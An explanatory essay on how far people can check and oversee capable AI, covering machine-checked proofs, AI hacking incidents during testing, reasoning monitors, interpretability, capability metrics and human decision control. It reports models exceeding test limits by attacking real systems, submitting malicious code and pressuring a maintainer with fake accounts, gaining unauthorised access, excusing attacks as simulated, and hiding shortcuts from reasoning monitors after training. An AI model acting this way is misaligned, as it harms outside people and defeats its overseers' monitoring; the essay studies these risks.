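Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Proofs are similar. Each step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a checker can take the steps one at a time. Someone looking for a proof has to choose among many possible steps, most of which don't lead to one. With ten plausible choices at each point, there are 10²⁰ ways to take twenty steps, but a checker only has to check the twenty steps in the finished proof.

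Vinge's Principle therefore doesn't limit checking. A person who could never have predicted Claude's proof can still know it is correct. In an article on Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic compares machine checking to checking a sum with a calculator, and notes that people can take months or years to understand a new result well enough to trust it.

Few real decisions can be checked in this way. If an AI advised a central bank to raise interest rates by half a point, nobody could write "this is the best rate for the country" in a form a proof checker could use, and the effects on jobs and prices would take a year or more to appear. Other decisions allow a partial check. A program can confirm that a school timetable never puts two classes in the same room at once, but not that the children will learn more from it. A firm can try a new price in one town first, though it will learn only about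 the effects it measures.

AI is currently strongest at tasks whose results are easy to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Developers can train a model on mathematics and coding problems by automatically rewarding correct answers. This kind of training is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

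This match between what AI does well and what people can check is lucky and may be temporary. A general superintelligence would, by definition, also outperform people at tasks whose results people can't check.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker can't verify that a theorem means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the definition, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake when they couldn't prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof.

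The Riemann hypothesis takes little work to state in Lean, but some other results take far more. The company Axiom recently announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the papers with code, the code did not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did. A proof of safety needs a definition of harm, which would be far harder to check than any of these.

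Programs that check proofs can have bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very good at finding bugs in software, including the program that checks Lean proofs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people began to worry that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. He had not seen any AI do this without being asked.

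As part of the response, Claude wrote a new checker called con-leche under Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. Mathematicians then used con-leche on the Riemann proof, so Claude both helped to find that proof and wrote one of the programs that checked it. Lean's official checker verified the proof about con-leche, and other checkers also accepted the Riemann proof, which makes the process less circular. A mistake would have had to get past all of them. Still, people are already using AI-built tools to check AI's work, even in the field where checking is easiest.

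People can also know that a proof is correct without understanding it. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements but proves none of them outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in an edition meant for reading. At ten seconds a line, reading that edition would take about 104 eight-hour days instead of 16 years.

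The length of an AI's first answer can therefore be a poor guide to how much people need to read to follow it. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand a superintelligence's plans. However, AI helped produce the shorter version, and nobody had to act on the proof before that version was ready.

### Models that attacked real systems

Tests of AI systems' hacking ability often use a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave such an exercise to Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took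 actions that affected real people and organisations.

In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted but still calls the incident serious. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models also acted against real people and organisations in AISI's tests.

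Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In July, Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. The search missed the fourth, which happened in January and was discovered only in August.

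### Did the developers foresee it?

Developers knew about the general tendencies but apparently did not expect these particular actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both tendencies in system cards, the reports it publishes about its models' behaviour. AISI would probably not have left the internet connected if it had expected about one run in five to affect outsiders. It has since stopped leaving it connected as standard practice.

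Repeated tests let people estimate how often an AI system will behave in a certain way. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, and if the runs were independent, the true rate for that exercise was probably between 11% and 35%. Rare behaviour is much harder to detect. Three incidents in 141,000 records is one in 47,000, so if every record were equally likely to contain one, a test of 1,000 runs would have only about a 2% chance of finding any. People could not estimate a rate at all for a decision that a superintelligence makes only once, such as how to respond to a new epidemic.

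AISI later replayed the exercise in a simulation to try to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models.

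AISI reports that the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

The replay suggests that what a model says about an action is a poor predictor of whether it will take that action. The same is true of people, but an employer can usually rely on a new employee's record in earlier jobs, while developers replace their models every few months.

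These incidents are weaker evidence for Vinge's view that people could not understand a superior mind. The attacks used methods that security specialists already knew, and investigators understood them once they read the records. Mythos 5's excuses were also bad. A more capable model might reason well enough to identify its targets as real and stop, or it might produce better excuses.

### Reading a model's reasoning

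People could predict an AI's actions much better if they could read its intentions beforehand. Current models usually write out some reasoning before they act, and AISI's researchers learned a lot from it. But Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications in this reasoning could make monitoring harder. Someone who reads a model's claim that its target is only part of a simulation may decide there is nothing to worry about. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation isn't real.

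Training can also make written reasoning less honest. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's reasoning as well. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The practice is sensible, but it depends on every developer giving up an easy way to make a model look better behaved.

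Interpretability researchers try to avoid this problem by studying the activity inside a neural network instead of what the model writes. Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a network's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses such tools to help monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

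A monitor of this kind can be useful even if it detects an attack only a second before it happens, because another program can then block it. That is enough to stop a single harmful command, but it helps much less against a plan in which every step looks harmless. The monitor also works only if people can recognise what the system's internal activity means. Nobody has tested these tools on a system that uses concepts people lack, because no such system exists.

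### How much work AI can do

AI has to be able to do the work before people hand decisions to it. METR measures this ability with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and at that rate they would grow tenfold in a year.

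A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so a manager can't assume it can be left alone for three working days. Someone or something has to find out which tasks it failed. That is easy if a task comes with an automatic test, but could take a person many hours if it doesn't.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best model therefore still falls short on most projects. Clients also chose and described each project, so even a score of 100% would show that AI could do the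 work, not that it was deciding which work to do.

AI companies have probably gone furthest in relying on AI. It writes most of the code at the leading ones and is speeding up their research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding of METR's study of this at Anthropic, which is that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase.

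Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and she reads METR's report as showing that the company already has.

None of this shows who makes the decisions. A laboratory could double its speed because AI runs the experiments that people choose, or because AI chooses better experiments. The speed-up would be the same, but people set the direction in the first case and may only approve it in the second. Outsiders can't easily tell which is closer to the truth. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found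 most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers.

### Decisions that people plainly made

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed one.

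This is good evidence that people can still switch off leading AI systems, at least in a country whose government has legal power over the developer. It is weaker evidence about how much people depend on these systems, because the withdrawal lasted 19 days and covered only two models from one company. Customers could turn to older models or to a competitor's. Switching off all advanced AI at once would be a much better test of whether a government could manage without it. The order also had to reach only one company, and withdrawing a model that many people had already downloaded would be far harder.

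People made the main choices in the Riemann case too. An Anthropic employee set Claude the problem in August. Alpöge guided the successful approach until, as he put it, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he decided when to release the proof. Many people hope to work with a superintelligence this way, with a person choosing the goal and the machine working out most of how to achieve it. It worked well here partly because the goal was so exact that nobody could disagree about whether Claude had reached it.

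### How to tell whether decisions have passed to AI

For the domination claim, a decision counts as having passed to AI if the outcome depends on the system's recommendation and hardly at all on the people who approve it. How often officials agree with an AI doesn't show whether this has happened. Two loan officers might each agree with its recommendations 95% of the time, one because they study every application and usually reach the same conclusion, and the other because they approve almost every recommendation without checking the application.

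Researchers could tell the two officers apart by giving each a set of past applications and choosing at random whether the screen recommends approval or refusal. If the first officer approves 62% of applications with a favourable recommendation and 58% with an unfavourable one, the AI changes the outcome in about 4% of cases. If the second officer's figures are 95% and 10%, the AI changes the outcome in about 85% of cases and is effectively making the decisions. The mammogram test, in which many radiologists followed wrong suggestions, was similar. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment across a government or a large company.

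The experiment doesn't account for applications that never reach an officer's screen. If software has already rejected most applications, it has made more of the decisions than the officer has, however carefully the officer studies the rest.

Anthropic's search for further security incidents shows how this can happen. The company widened its search to about 481 million records. A simple scan found signs of internet access in 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes each, one person would have needed about 770,000 hours, or roughly 380 years of full-time work, to review them. Nobody would have read most of these records otherwise, so using Claude probably made the search much better. But it also meant that Claude, whose own conduct was under investigation, decided which records were worth a person's attention.

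The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The people who designed this search also already knew what those four looked like. Anthropic could test it better by hiding a few hundred invented incidents of different kinds among the records and counting how many of them Claude reports.
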